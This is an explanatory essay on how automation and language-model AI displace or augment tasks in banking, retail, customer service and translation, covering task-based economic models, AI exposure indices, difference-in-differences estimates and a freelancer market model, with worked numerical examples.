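# Automation in Finance, Retail and Translation: Which Tasks Machines Take Over and Which They Help Workers Do

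## Jobs as bundles of tasks

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people would otherwise do. In finance, retail and translation it has come in several waves: cash machines and self-service checkouts, online banking and shopping, machine translation, and most recently chatbots built on large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text. Public debate tends to focus on how many jobs each wave will destroy, while economists mostly start with tasks. A task is one piece of work with its own output, such as counting out cash or correcting a draft translation. A job is a bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do, and a machine can take over one task, speed up another and leave the rest unchanged.

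Consider a bank teller who works 40 hours a week. The hours in the table are invented for illustration.

| Task | Hours before | What the machine does | Hours after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking deposits and paying out cash | 16 | A cash machine does the task | 0 |
| Answering questions about accounts and fees | 10 | Software finds the record and drafts a reply, which halves the time | 5 |
| Checking identity documents and forms | 6 | Nothing | 6 |
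| Opening accounts, selling cards and loans | 5 | Nothing | 5 |
| Sorting out disputed payments and suspected fraud | 3 | Nothing | 3 |
| Total | 40 | | 19 |

The cash work is an example of displacement, in which a machine does a task people used to do for pay, so fewer paid hours go into it. Answering questions is an example of augmentation, in which a worker still does the task, but faster or better with a machine's help. Together, the two changes free 21 hours of the teller's week.

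Some of those hours may fill up again. Somebody has to load the cash machine, trace its errors and show customers how it works. These are new tasks, meaning work for people that did not exist before the technology. Banking may also become cheaper or more convenient, so that customers open more accounts and ask more questions. This extra demand for labour, which arises when automation makes a product cheaper or better and people buy more of it, is called the productivity effect.

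### Work that follows explicit rules

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, proposed a way to predict which tasks in such a table machines will take over, and much later research builds on it. They called a task routine if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. The word does not mean easy or low-paid. Bookkeeping takes training, yet much of it is routine. Most adults can drive through city traffic or decipher a scrawled cheque, but in 2003 these tasks did not count as routine because nobody could write down the steps. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had made the underlying point in 1966: "We can know more than we can tell." Economists now call this Polanyi's paradox, as Autor does in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014).

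The three economists used this definition to predict how computers would affect each kind of work. Computers would replace people in record-keeping, calculation, sorting, repetitive assembly and repetitive customer service, such as the work of a bank teller. They would make people more valuable in medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling and managing, where the work consists of solving problems and dealing with other people. They would have little effect on cleaning and truck driving. A machine could affect a job without doing everything the worker did. The economists noted that cash machines had already taken over many of a teller's functions, although they could not verify a signature or chat while counting the change.

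The reason for expecting gains as well as losses lies in a short formula for output:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Here L_R is routine labour, C is computer capital, L_N is nonroutine labour, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of nonroutine work in production. The plus sign means that computers replace routine labour one for one, so a routine worker cannot earn more than the price of the computing that does the same work, and that price keeps falling. The multiplication sign means that each kind of work makes the other more productive. As routine work becomes cheaper and more plentiful, an hour of nonroutine work produces more, as when better bibliographic searches improve a lawyer's research. When the price of computing falls by 1 percent, nonroutine pay rises relative to routine pay by 1/β percent, which is 2 percent if β is one half. Some workers then switch to nonroutine tasks.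 The economy uses more routine work than before, and machines supply all of the increase.

To test the model, Autor and colleagues measured what people do at work using the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for which examiners from the US Department of Labor had rated more than 12,000 occupations. They matched these ratings to census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. Measured in percentiles of the 1960 distribution of jobs, routine cognitive work fell by 8.7 points between 1970 and 1998 and routine manual work by 4.3. Analytic work rose by 6.8 points and interactive work, such as managing and persuading, by 11.5. The changes were largest in the industries that computerised fastest. In the 1960s, before computers had spread, the same comparison between industries showed small and statistically insignificant differences.

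Jobs also changed while keeping the same titles. The government's 1976 careers handbook described secretaries who typed and took shorthand. By 2000, secretaries were training new staff and doing research on the internet. An analyst who only counted secretaries would miss this change.

The direction of these shifts is better established than their size. The dictionary covered service jobs thinly and defined some of its measures loosely. The paper's best-known figure is that task changes explain 60 percent of the estimated growth in relative demand for college-educated workers from 1970 to 1998. This figure depends on the assumption that computers spread for reasons unrelated to how firms design jobs, although firms choose their computers and job designs together. The economists regarded that part of their analysis as mainly illustrative.

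### Tasks that nobody could write down as rules

The rule always depended on the state of technology. In 2003 its proposers wrote that nonroutine cognitive tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers, and noted in a footnote that pattern-recognising software, including neural networks, was under development. Language programs at the time handled idioms and metaphors poorly.

Large language models get around the obstacle because nobody has to be able to state the rules for them. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers over a vast number of examples until its output resembles them. Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, accordingly describes AI as effective at acquiring tacit knowledge, which earlier software lacked. A translator may be unable to explain why a phrase sounds wrong, and a customer service agent may not know how they calm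 an angry caller, but a model can learn from millions of texts in which translators and agents did this well. Language models now also draft legal writing, which the 2003 paper placed among the tasks that computers would only support.

So "routine" has become a poorer guide to what machines can do. Tasks with explicit rules can still be automated, but lacking such rules no longer protects a task from automation. This change appears in exposure scores, which estimate the share of a job's tasks that a machine could do or speed up. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored about 19,000 tasks and found the highest exposure in management, science and engineering and the lowest in maintenance, agriculture and construction. Those scores correlate at 0.72 with a well-known set that other researchers made after language models arrived, but show no positive relationship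 with earlier sets. Language models did at least part of the scoring in both newer sets, which may inflate the correlation between them.

### Displacement, the productivity effect and new tasks

How much work is left for people depends on more than what machines can do. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, attribute changes in the demand for labour to three forces. Displacement lowers demand, and the productivity effect and the creation of new tasks, which they call reinstatement, raise it.

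Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a branch has ten tellers like the one above, who together work 400 hours a week. The cash machine displaces 160 hours and the faster answers save another 50, which leaves 190. New tasks add 4 hours per teller, so the total is 230. If cheaper service brings in 20 percent more business and the work grows in proportion, the branch needs 276 hours, or about seven tellers. Business would have to grow by 74 percent to keep all ten tellers busy.

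In theory, the forces need not cancel out. A machine that costs slightly less than a worker displaces just as many hours as one that costs a tenth as much, but it hardly lowers the price of the service, so there is little new business to make up for the loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these "so-so" technologies and argue that they are worse for workers than much more productive ones. They attributed the slowdown in US employment growth over the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth. They inferred these forces from industry-level data rather than counting tasks, so the accuracy of their breakdown depends on their model.

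### How a tool can help every worker and still reduce their number

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, divide technologies into five categories: those that make workers more effective at their existing tasks, make machines more effective, automate tasks, level out differences in expertise, or create new tasks. They consider only the last category unambiguously good for workers, so technologies that help workers do their existing tasks may also be a concern.

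The teller's question-answering software belongs to the first. Each teller answers twice as many questions an hour, but if customers have no more questions than before, the branch needs half the hours to answer them. The same can happen when something other than labour limits output. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, that making workers more efficient can reduce employment when firms have little room to expand output. If a branch's premises and systems can handle at most 600 customers a day and each teller serves 60, the branch needs ten tellers. If a new tool lets each serve 80, it needs seven and a half. Each teller is more productive, but whether the bank keeps all ten depends on how much more it can sell with the time saved.

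Pay can move separately from employment. Autor compares air traffic controllers, whose median pay in the United States was $132,250 in 2022, with crossing guards, who earned $33,380. Both prevent collisions, but almost anyone can work as a crossing guard, while few people can direct air traffic. A tool that lets many more people do skilled work well can therefore raise employment in an occupation and lower its wages. If a machine takes over only the simple tasks, wages may rise instead.

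The same tool may also help one worker and harm another. In the model in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026), a firm can preserve a top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to perform the automated task. For instance, software that prepares a loan adviser's paperwork can help the adviser but eliminate the job of the junior clerk who used to prepare it.

Employers do not automate every task that a machine could do, because when a job is split up, someone has to hand over the work and explain the context, and mistakes happen along the way. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu argue that exposure to AI is therefore an incomplete guide to its effect on an occupation. Employers pay for whole jobs, they argue, so the effect depends partly on how hard the tasks are to separate. Counting cash is easy to separate from the rest of a bank teller's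 job, but checking a customer's identity is hard to separate from discussing a disputed payment when the teller does both at once.

There is still little direct evidence on how bundles are changing. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, compared a sample of ChatGPT conversations with job postings on Upwork, a large marketplace for freelancers. The pattern looked like substitution in 43 of 63 categories of work. Those that were more common in ChatGPT use, relative to their earlier place on Upwork, lost share of the postings, and less common ones gained share. Content writing is the clearest case, and its postings fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. The other 20 categories showed the opposite pattern. Postings that involved AI asked for slightly more tasks on average than others, and more often combined tasks that clients had seldom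 requested together. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in the subject. The two datasets do not follow the same people, so the study cannot show that any particular client used ChatGPT in place of a freelancer.

### Difference-in-differences

Employment rises and falls for many reasons, so most research on the effects of AI has to separate AI from other causes. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a similar unaffected group.

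Suppose one bank gives its tellers new software in January and a similar bank in the same region does not. Over the year, the first bank goes from 1,000 tellers to 940, a fall of 6 percent, and the second goes from 800 to 776, a fall of 3 percent. Because the second bank shrank without the software, we can't attribute all 60 of the first bank's lost jobs to it. If the first bank had also shrunk by 3 percent, it would have 970 tellers. It has 940, so the estimated effect of the software is a loss of 30 jobs, or 3 percentage points: (−6) − (−3) = −3.

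The estimate assumes that the two banks would have followed parallel trends without the software. Researchers check whether they did so in earlier years, which helps but doesn't prove that they would have in the year in question. For example, the first bank may have bought the software because it was already planning to close branches. The software may also affect the second bank. If customers leave it for faster service at the first, some of its losses are due to the software, and the estimate doesn't count them.

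The result also shows only how the first bank changed relative to the second. If the first bank had kept its 1,000 tellers while the second grew by 3 percent, the method would give the same −3 even though nobody had lost a job.

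## Scoring which tasks a machine could do

Researchers who compare hundreds of occupations use exposure scores, because nobody can fill in a table like the bank teller's for every workplace. To produce most of these scores, a research team takes a published list of the tasks in each occupation, and people or an AI model rate what a machine could do with each task. The team then weights each task and adds up the weighted ratings to get one number per occupation.

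### The task list

The usual list of tasks is O*NET, a US government database that replaced the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. The edition that researchers used in 2023 covers 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks, and it marks each task as core or supplemental. Other countries keep their own lists, such as the Polish labour ministry's, which has 2,541 occupations and 29,753 tasks. ISCO-08, the international classification that statisticians use to compare countries, has only 3,265 tasks. It lists about eight tasks per occupation, compared with 19 in O*NET, so it describes each job in much less detail.

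### The 2023 rubric and its formula

The standard way of rating tasks for large language models comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Raters give a task E0 if a language model would save little or no time or would lower the quality of the result. They give it E1 if a chatbot such as ChatGPT could on its own cut the time at least in half without lowering quality. They give it E2 if the chatbot alone could not do this but software built on top of it could, such as a program that connects it to a company's records. The researchers acknowledged that the 50 percent threshold was somewhat arbitrary, and they set it high because they expected real savings to fall short of the raters' estimates.

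The score of an occupation is a weighted sum:

Exposure = Σ wᵢ × rᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of task i, and the weights within an occupation add up to 1. In the standard version, a core task gets twice the weight of a supplemental one. The rating rᵢ is 1 for E1 and 0 for E0. The researchers tried three values for E2, so each occupation has three scores. The lowest, α, sets E2 to 0 and counts only what a chatbot can do alone. The highest, ζ, sets E2 to 1, as if firms had already built all the extra software. Their main measure, β, sets E2 to 0.5.

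The bank teller from the previous section can serve as an example. The ratings below are invented, as the hours were, and the last task counts as supplemental.

| Task | Weight | Rating | Reason | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking deposits and paying out cash | 2/9 | E0 | A language model cannot handle banknotes | 16 |
| Answering questions about accounts and fees | 2/9 | E2 | The model needs access to the bank's records | 10 |
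| Checking identity documents and forms | 2/9 | E2 | The model needs image software | 6 |
| Opening accounts, selling cards and loans | 2/9 | E0 | Most of the time goes on talking to the customer | 5 |
| Sorting out disputed payments and suspected fraud | 1/9 | E1 | A chatbot can draft the letters and case notes | 3 |

This gives an α of 1/9, or 0.11, a β of 1/9 plus half of 4/9, or 0.33, and a ζ of 5/9, or 0.56. The cash work adds nothing to any of these scores, even though a cash machine can do all of it, because the rubric covers only language models and the software built on them.

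Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, both applied the rubric. The human raters were the researchers and annotators who had experience reviewing the output of OpenAI's models. The humans and GPT-4 agreed on 81 percent of the ratings that determine α, but each gave E1 to only about 15 percent of tasks, so they would have agreed about 75 percent of the time if both had assigned E1 at random at that rate. For ζ they agreed on 82 percent of ratings, and the correlation was much higher (0.65, against 0.22 for α). They therefore agreed more closely on whether language models could ever help with a task than on whether a chatbot alone was enough.

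In the human ratings, the average occupation had an α of 0.14, a β of 0.30 and a ζ of 0.46. About 80 percent of US workers were in occupations where language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks, and 19 percent were in occupations where they could affect at least half. Interpreters and translators had the highest α of any occupation, at 76.5 percent, and a β of 82.4 percent. This ranking weighted every task equally, so a list of 17 tasks would produce both figures if 13 were rated E1, two E2 and two E0.

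### Measures since 2023

Most of the people who rated tasks for Eloundou and colleagues knew language models well but had never done the jobs. For its 2025 index, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, instead surveyed 1,640 employed people in Poland (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI and Jobs*). Each was asked to rate 35 tasks from their own broad occupational group, such as clerical work or management, from 0 (generative AI has no potential to automate the task) to 100 (full potential). After removing respondents who mostly answered "don't know", the researchers had 52,558 ratings of 2,861 tasks.

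The survey respondents worked in the field they were asked about, but they were not necessarily experts on every task in it, or on AI. Half of them had never used a generative AI tool, and for 91.5 percent of the tasks they did not report doing anything similar in their own job. A panel of labour-market specialists therefore reviewed 608 of the tasks. They lowered the score for welding from 0.43 to 0.05 and raised the score for estimating a household budget from 0.37 to 0.64. The researchers used two language models to weigh the survey's score against the panel's for each of these tasks, and then to adjust the other 2,253 in the same way. A model then rated every task in ISCO-08, using the results as examples, and the researchers checked by hand the scores that had changed most since a 2023 index.

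An occupation's score in the ILO index is the average of its task scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also report the standard deviation, which measures how much the task scores vary, and sort the exposed occupations into four bands that together include about a quarter of all workers. Occupations in the top band, Gradient 4, have an average of at least 0.6 and little variation between tasks. These 13 occupations, mostly clerical, employ 3.3 percent of the world's workers.

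The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, starts from abilities instead. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) covers nine domains, including language, problem solving and social interaction. Each domain has a five-level scale, and when the OECD introduced the scales it placed the AI systems of the time between levels 2 and 3. Under the OECD's procedure, job experts first judge which level an occupation requires. Statistical and AI methods then extend these judgements to the tasks in O*NET and its European equivalent. The final score is the gap between what the work requires and what AI can do, so a low number means high exposure. According to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026), the index covers about 900 occupations, and the gap is 0.8 for office and administrative support and 2.6 for sales. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but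 could there be an upside?* gives the largest gaps as 5.8 for legal and education work and 6.4 for community and social service.

None of these scores separates tasks that a machine would take over from tasks where it would help a worker. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) tries to make this distinction for each country. A language model from Google rated 18,797 O*NET tasks under the conditions of 124 countries, giving 2.3 million ratings. Each task gets a level from 0, where no current technology could credibly take work off people, to 3, where technology could take over most of the task. For tasks at levels 2 and 3, which count as exposed, the model also judged whether the technology would mainly replace labour, mainly make workers more productive, or could plausibly do either, depending on how the firm organises the work. The Atlas covers robots and ordinary software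 as well as AI. The teller's cash work would probably be rated level 3 and mainly replacing labour, even without AI, while answering questions might be level 2, where the technology could either replace labour or make workers more productive.

The share of exposed tasks runs from 3.3 percent in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China. In every country, more tasks are open to substitution alone than to augmentation alone, but the largest group, roughly 45 to 55 percent of exposed tasks, is open to both. Exposure scores alone therefore can't predict job losses, which depend partly on choices that employers have yet to make. The same task can be exposed in one country and not in another. Checking a land title is easier to automate where a digital registry exists than where the answer depends on what a local official knows. In low-income countries, ratings made for US conditions would wrongly mark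 43.2 percent of tasks as exposed, compared with 6.7 percent in high-income countries.

A single language model produced all of these labels, so their accuracy depends heavily on that model. External checks are fairly encouraging. Across 18,739 tasks, the scores correlate at 0.54 with GPT-4's ratings from 2023. The country-specific scores also predicted firms' use of technology better than fixed industry scores did in 11 of the 12 countries where Garg and colleagues could test this.

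The measures so far concern what machines could do. *Labor market impacts*, published in March 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced a score called observed exposure, which adds data on what people use Claude for. A task counts only if the 2023 ratings mark it as one a language model could speed up and people use Claude for it often enough at work. It gets full weight where Claude does it automatically and half weight where a person works with Claude on it. The score then weights each task by the working time it takes. Suppose the teller's bank uses Claude to answer customers automatically, tellers draft their dispute letters with it, and nobody uses it to check documents. Observed exposure would be (10 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) / 40, or about 0.29.

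Actual use was far below what the ratings suggest is possible. In computer and mathematical occupations, β is 94 percent and observed exposure is 33 percent. Authorising drug refills at a pharmacy has the highest possible rating, yet Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of about 800 occupations, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives and then data entry keyers, at 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and bartenders, had an observed exposure of zero. The data cover only Claude, so they leave out work that people do with other companies' models.

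### Four jobs side by side

The ILO index has scores for all four jobs that the later sections follow. For customer service, the table uses the index's category of contact centre information clerks.

| Occupation | ILO average | Standard deviation | ILO band | Results on other measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translators and interpreters | 0.59 | 0.11 | Gradient 3 | β of 82.4 percent |
| Bank tellers | 0.58 | 0.09 | Gradient 3 | OECD gap of 0.8 for office and administrative support |
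| Customer service agents | 0.58 | 0.06 | Gradient 3 | Observed exposure between 67 and 75 percent; OECD gap of 0.8 for office and administrative support |
| Cashiers | 0.39 | 0.14 | Gradient 1 | OECD gap of 2.6 for sales |

The OECD figures are averages for broad groups, which can be a poor guide to any one job. US statistics class tellers and customer service representatives as office and administrative support, and cashiers as sales workers. Eloundou and colleagues give tellers and customer service representatives as examples of jobs that take three to twelve months of preparation. The average β of all such jobs is only 0.16, but customer service ranks second in Anthropic's data.

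For translators, the scores of 82.4 percent and 0.59 can both be right because they measure different things. The first is the percentage of tasks that a language model could make at least twice as fast. The second is an average of how fully generative AI could do each task. A translator might correct a machine's draft in half the time it would take to translate from scratch, which doubles the translator's speed even though the machine has not done the whole task.

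The ILO index puts translators, tellers and customer service agents within 0.01 of one another, a difference far too small for the ratings to support. The standard deviations of the task scores are more informative. Customer service agents have the smallest, so nearly all their tasks score near the middle of the scale and few are clearly safe from automation. Cashiers have the largest, and although their average score is low, they are in Gradient 1 because some of their tasks score above 0.5.

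Cashiers have a low average because the survey asked only about generative AI, which a self-service checkout does not need. The teller's cash work scored zero for the same reason. Judging whether any machine could take over a cashier's tasks requires a measure like the Atlas, which includes ordinary software and robots.

### How scores go wrong

The weights given to tasks can change a score as much as the ratings do. The teller's β was 0.33 with double weight for core tasks. It rises to 0.40 if all five tasks count equally and falls to 0.28 if they are weighted by the hours they take. The ILO index weights all tasks equally because neither ISCO-08 nor the Polish list records how often workers do each one. Equal weights gave barbers a fairly high score in *GPTs are GPTs*, presumably because cutting hair counts no more than minor record-keeping. When Eloundou and colleagues used O*NET's importance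 ratings as weights, their overall findings hardly changed. The choice of weights therefore matters more to a reader looking up one occupation than to a study of the whole economy.

The task descriptions also cause errors. O*NET groups tasks under shared activities, and one of these, carrying out financial transactions, covers both casino cashiers, who hand over money at a window, and online merchants, who send an email. Human raters mostly judged such activities without knowing the occupation. Some descriptions are also out of date. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, found that O*NET still had photographers loading film and graphic designers pasting up layouts by hand, while the designers' list did not mention AI image generators. They think such lags make scores too low for the occupations that AI has changed most.

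Ratings of what AI can do go out of date faster than lists of tasks. Eloundou and colleagues rated models from the GPT-3.5 generation, and the OECD's first placement of AI on its scales describes the systems of November 2024. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga cite an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the length of the tasks AI can complete on its own has doubled about every three months since 2024. Old ratings can also be too high. In 2023 the ILO gave some clerical tasks, such as taking meeting notes and scheduling appointments, scores of up to 0.9. Gmyrek and colleagues lowered these scores after two years of experience showed how much human effort the tasks still took. They also raised the scores of bank tellers, translators and web developers.

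Observed exposure is a newer measure, but it uses the 2023 ratings to decide which tasks language models can speed up. A task that models have learned to do since then therefore scores zero, no matter how many people use Claude for it. This has had little effect so far, because only 3 percent of the Claude use in Anthropic's data was for tasks that the 2023 raters marked E0. The AI company Cohere (2026) has traced how the same ratings spread into policy analyses, where their limits compound one another.

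Most scores also leave out the reasons an employer might not use a machine that works, the simplest of which is cost. If a tool halves the ten minutes a day that a teller spends on a form, it saves about 21 hours over 250 working days. At $20 an hour, that is worth roughly $420, so a bank would not pay $600 a year for the tool. Most scores would still count the task as exposed. The Atlas includes cost in its definition of exposure, but the 2023 rubric and the ILO index cover only what is technically possible.

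Laws and professional rules can rule out a tool that is cheap and works well. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga rate these barriers on a separate scale. They estimate that 40.2 percent of US labour time, weighted by economic value, goes to tasks that AI could help with and that involve neither physical work nor such barriers. Another 19.6 percent goes to tasks where professional standards, legislation or the need for a morally responsible person are barriers to AI. Customers and companies may also be reluctant to use AI. Gmyrek and colleagues doubt that many viewers would want an avatar to read the evening news, and think banks may hesitate to leave mortgage approvals to AI.

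### Why the measures differ

Different measures can also rank different jobs as the most exposed. According to the ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), Schaal's scores had no positive relationship to the older indices, which pointed to low-paid repetitive work. Even measures in current use differ widely. Gimbel, Kendall and Kulsakdinun (2026), at the Budget Lab at Yale, compared seven leading ones and found the weakest agreement among the most exposed occupations, as Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga report.

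Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga think exposure indexes disagree because of their definitions. A single score combines whether AI can do the thinking a task requires, whether the task needs a physical presence and whether the rules allow a machine to do it, and each index combines these differently. That is probably part of the explanation. But in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) held the definition constant by giving three leading language models the same rubric and tasks. The average exposure score still differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, and agreement fell as low as 57 percent.

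Many difference-in-differences studies of jobs use exposure scores to decide which workers belong to the affected group. When Yin and colleagues changed only the model that rated exposure, a US county-level estimate went from a significant negative effect to an insignificant positive one. Findings that rest on one set of ratings therefore need to be checked against others.

Data on actual use don't depend on raters' guesses, but the people who use a particular chatbot are not a representative sample of workers. When Yin and Ogut (2026) reweighted usage-based measures to match the US workforce, the estimates shrank by 42 to 93 percent. They add that such data measure how AI helps its current users better than they measure how it replaces other workers. *Artificial Intelligence & Labor* (2026) compared the exposure metrics compiled by the Yale Budget Lab with Claude use in 586 occupations and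 found less use in office jobs than their exposure would suggest.

### What a high score lets a reader conclude

A high score is a reasonable sign that people will use AI for some of an occupation's tasks. In Anthropic's data, 97 percent of Claude use was for tasks that the 2023 raters had marked E1 or E2. Garg and colleagues found that people in countries with higher Atlas scores devoted a larger share of their ChatGPT and Claude use to work, after allowing for income and internet access.

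A high exposure score does not mean that an occupation will shrink. Researchers at Northwestern University point out in *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* that "exposure" may mean that AI can automate some tasks, that productivity will rise or that jobs will disappear, and that public debate conflates these meanings. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* notes that studies using exposure scores have found positive, negative and neutral effects on employment. Government forecasts of job growth for 2024 to 2034 show no relationship with β. Forecast growth is slightly lower for occupations with more observed exposure, by 0.6 percentage points for every 10 points of exposure, but actual growth may differ.

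The nature of a job's tasks may not reliably predict whether the job will be lost. A prominent earlier index of offshoring classified about a quarter of US jobs as able to move abroad, but Anthropic notes that ten years later most of those jobs had had healthy employment growth.

The scores can give a rough estimate of how much time machines could save. In the teller example, tasks rated E1 or E2 take up 19 hours a week, and both ratings mean that a machine could at least halve the time a task takes. If the ratings are right, and if the bank buys all the software and its staff use it, each teller saves at least nine and a half hours a week.

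## When saved time means fewer jobs

A teller who saves nine and a half hours of a 40-hour week can serve the same customers in 30.5 hours. The bank then needs 24 percent fewer teller hours, and it would have to bring in 31 percent more work to keep everyone busy. Whether it can depends mainly on how much of the saving reaches customers as lower prices and how much more business they bring in response.

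### The basic sum

Let s be the share of hours per unit that a tool saves, d the share by which the price falls, and e the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Suppose that a unit takes h hours and customers buy Q units, so that the work takes Q × h hours. With the tool, each unit takes h × (1 − s) hours. The price is now 1 − d times what it was, and if the elasticity is the same at every price, customers buy Q × (1 − d)^(−e) units. Multiplying the new hours per unit by the new quantity, and dividing by the old total, gives the factor by which the work changes:

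Headcount factor = (1 − s) × (1 − d)^(−e)

The factor applies to headcount as well as hours if each person works the same hours as before. The table shows the results for a tool that saves 30 percent of the hours (s = 0.3).

| Price elasticity (e) | Price falls 30 percent (saving fully passed on) | Price falls 15 percent (half passed on) | Price does not fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
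| 1 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 1.20 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 0.97 | 0.70 |

If the price falls by the same share as the hours, the firm cuts jobs when the price elasticity of demand is below 1 and hires when it is above 1. If only half the saving reaches customers, even an elasticity of 2 leaves 3 percent fewer jobs, and keeping them all takes an elasticity of about 2.2.

Full pass-through is a strong assumption because wages are only part of the price. If labour makes up 60 percent of the price, a 30 percent saving in hours lowers costs by at most 18 percent, before counting the cost of the tool. The price elasticity of demand would then have to be about 1.8 to keep headcount level, even if the firm kept none of the saving as profit.

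Demand can also be more elastic for one firm than for its whole industry. A translation agency that cuts its price can win clients from other agencies, so its sales may rise sharply even if total demand for translation barely changes. One firm adding staff after buying a tool is therefore weak evidence that its industry will. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, includes the elasticity of demand among six questions to ask before turning an exposure score into a forecast, but he does not estimate it for any occupation.

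### When customers can use the tool themselves

The basic calculation leaves out customers who stop buying because they can now do the work themselves, such as a client who can paste text into a chatbot instead of hiring a translator. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, built a model in which AI both lowers the worker's costs and shrinks the worker's market.

In the model, n freelancers sell the same service. Each decides how much to supply, knowing that the price falls as total supply rises, a setting known as Cournot competition. The share of a job's tasks that AI can complete is a, from 0 to 1. A job costs the freelancer c without AI and (1 − a)c with it. The price is S(a) − b × (total supply), where S(a) is the market size and the constant b sets how fast the price falls. The researchers assume that the market shrinks as a rises, slowly at first and then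 faster, because they expect clients who adopt AI to encourage others to do the same.

Each freelancer picks the quantity q that gives the highest profit. Solving this for all n of them at once gives the formula in the conference version of the paper, *AI and Freelancers*:

q = (S(a) − (1 − a)c) / ((n + 1)b)

When a rises a little, the top of the fraction changes by S′(a) + c, where c is the cost saving and S′(a), the negative slope of the market-size curve, is the lost business. As long as the saving is larger than the loss, every freelancer gets more jobs and more profit. The two are equal at the inflection point, where S′(a) + c = 0, and beyond it each improvement in AI reduces both jobs and profit.

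If S(a) = 10 − 5a² and c = 4, the slope of S is −10a, so the inflection point is at a = 0.4. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that a freelancer's only cost is time.

| Share of tasks AI can do (a) | Market size S(a) | Cost per job (1 − a)c | Jobs, proportional to | Hours worked, proportional to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 9.2 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 4.1 |
| 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.2 |
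| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

At the model's inflection point, each freelancer has 13 percent more projects and 28 percent more profit than at the start, but works 32 percent fewer hours. This benefits self-employed translators who sell finished translations, but an agency that pays translators by the hour would need about a third fewer of them. The model can't show how the number of translators would change because it holds that number fixed.

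A fall in freelancers' earnings is not enough to show that AI has passed the inflection point. With nine freelancers in this example, each one's revenue falls by 24 percent between a = 0 and a = 0.4 because the price drops, even though profit rises. A fall in the number of jobs is better evidence.

Gains come first and losses later because of the assumed shape of S(a). If the clients willing to switch did so at once, the market would shrink quickly and then level off, and better AI could hurt freelancers early and help them later. Qiao and colleagues also acknowledge that their model cannot predict where an occupation's inflection point lies.

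### The test on a freelance platform

To test the model, Qiao and colleagues collected the work histories of freelancers on a large platform that serves more than 180 countries. They compared translators with construction designers, whose work ChatGPT was unlikely to affect, before and after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. The data cover May to October 2022 and January to October 2023. They matched each translator to a designer with a similar record of experience, jobs, prices and ratings, which left 2,276 people, and estimated the effect with difference-in-differences.

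Relative to the designers, translators accepted 9.0 percent fewer translation jobs a month and earned 29.7 percent less from them. The gap in jobs grew from 7.4 percent in January 2023 to 12.5 percent in September. Translators with an above-average number of past jobs lost about 14 percent of their jobs, compared with about 4 percent for the others. The researchers suggest that experience may have stopped giving translators an advantage, or that the more experienced ones expected the decline and left. Web developers accepted 6.4 percent more jobs than the designers and earned 66.5 percent more. Qiao and colleagues conclude that AI had passed the inflection point for translation but not for web development.

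The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The researchers repeated the analysis with two other methods of building the comparison group. The first, a synthetic control, weights designers so that their combined earlier record tracks that of the freelancers under study. The second keeps more than twice as many people as matching did and gives more weight to those who resemble the other group.

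| Method | Translators' jobs | Translators' earnings | Web developers' jobs | Web developers' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | −9.0% | −29.7% | +6.4% | +66.5% |
| Synthetic control | −5.4% | −15.5% | +3.9% | +23.1% |
| Weighting | −4.0% | −11.6% | +3.6% | +32.7% |

Another problem with the percentages is that they come from the logarithm of each person's monthly jobs and earnings, and most of those figures are zero. Before matching, translators had accepted a translation job in only 19 percent of the months in the data. The regression includes every month for every person, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers must have altered the zeros. The usual method is to add one to every figure, but they do not say what they did.

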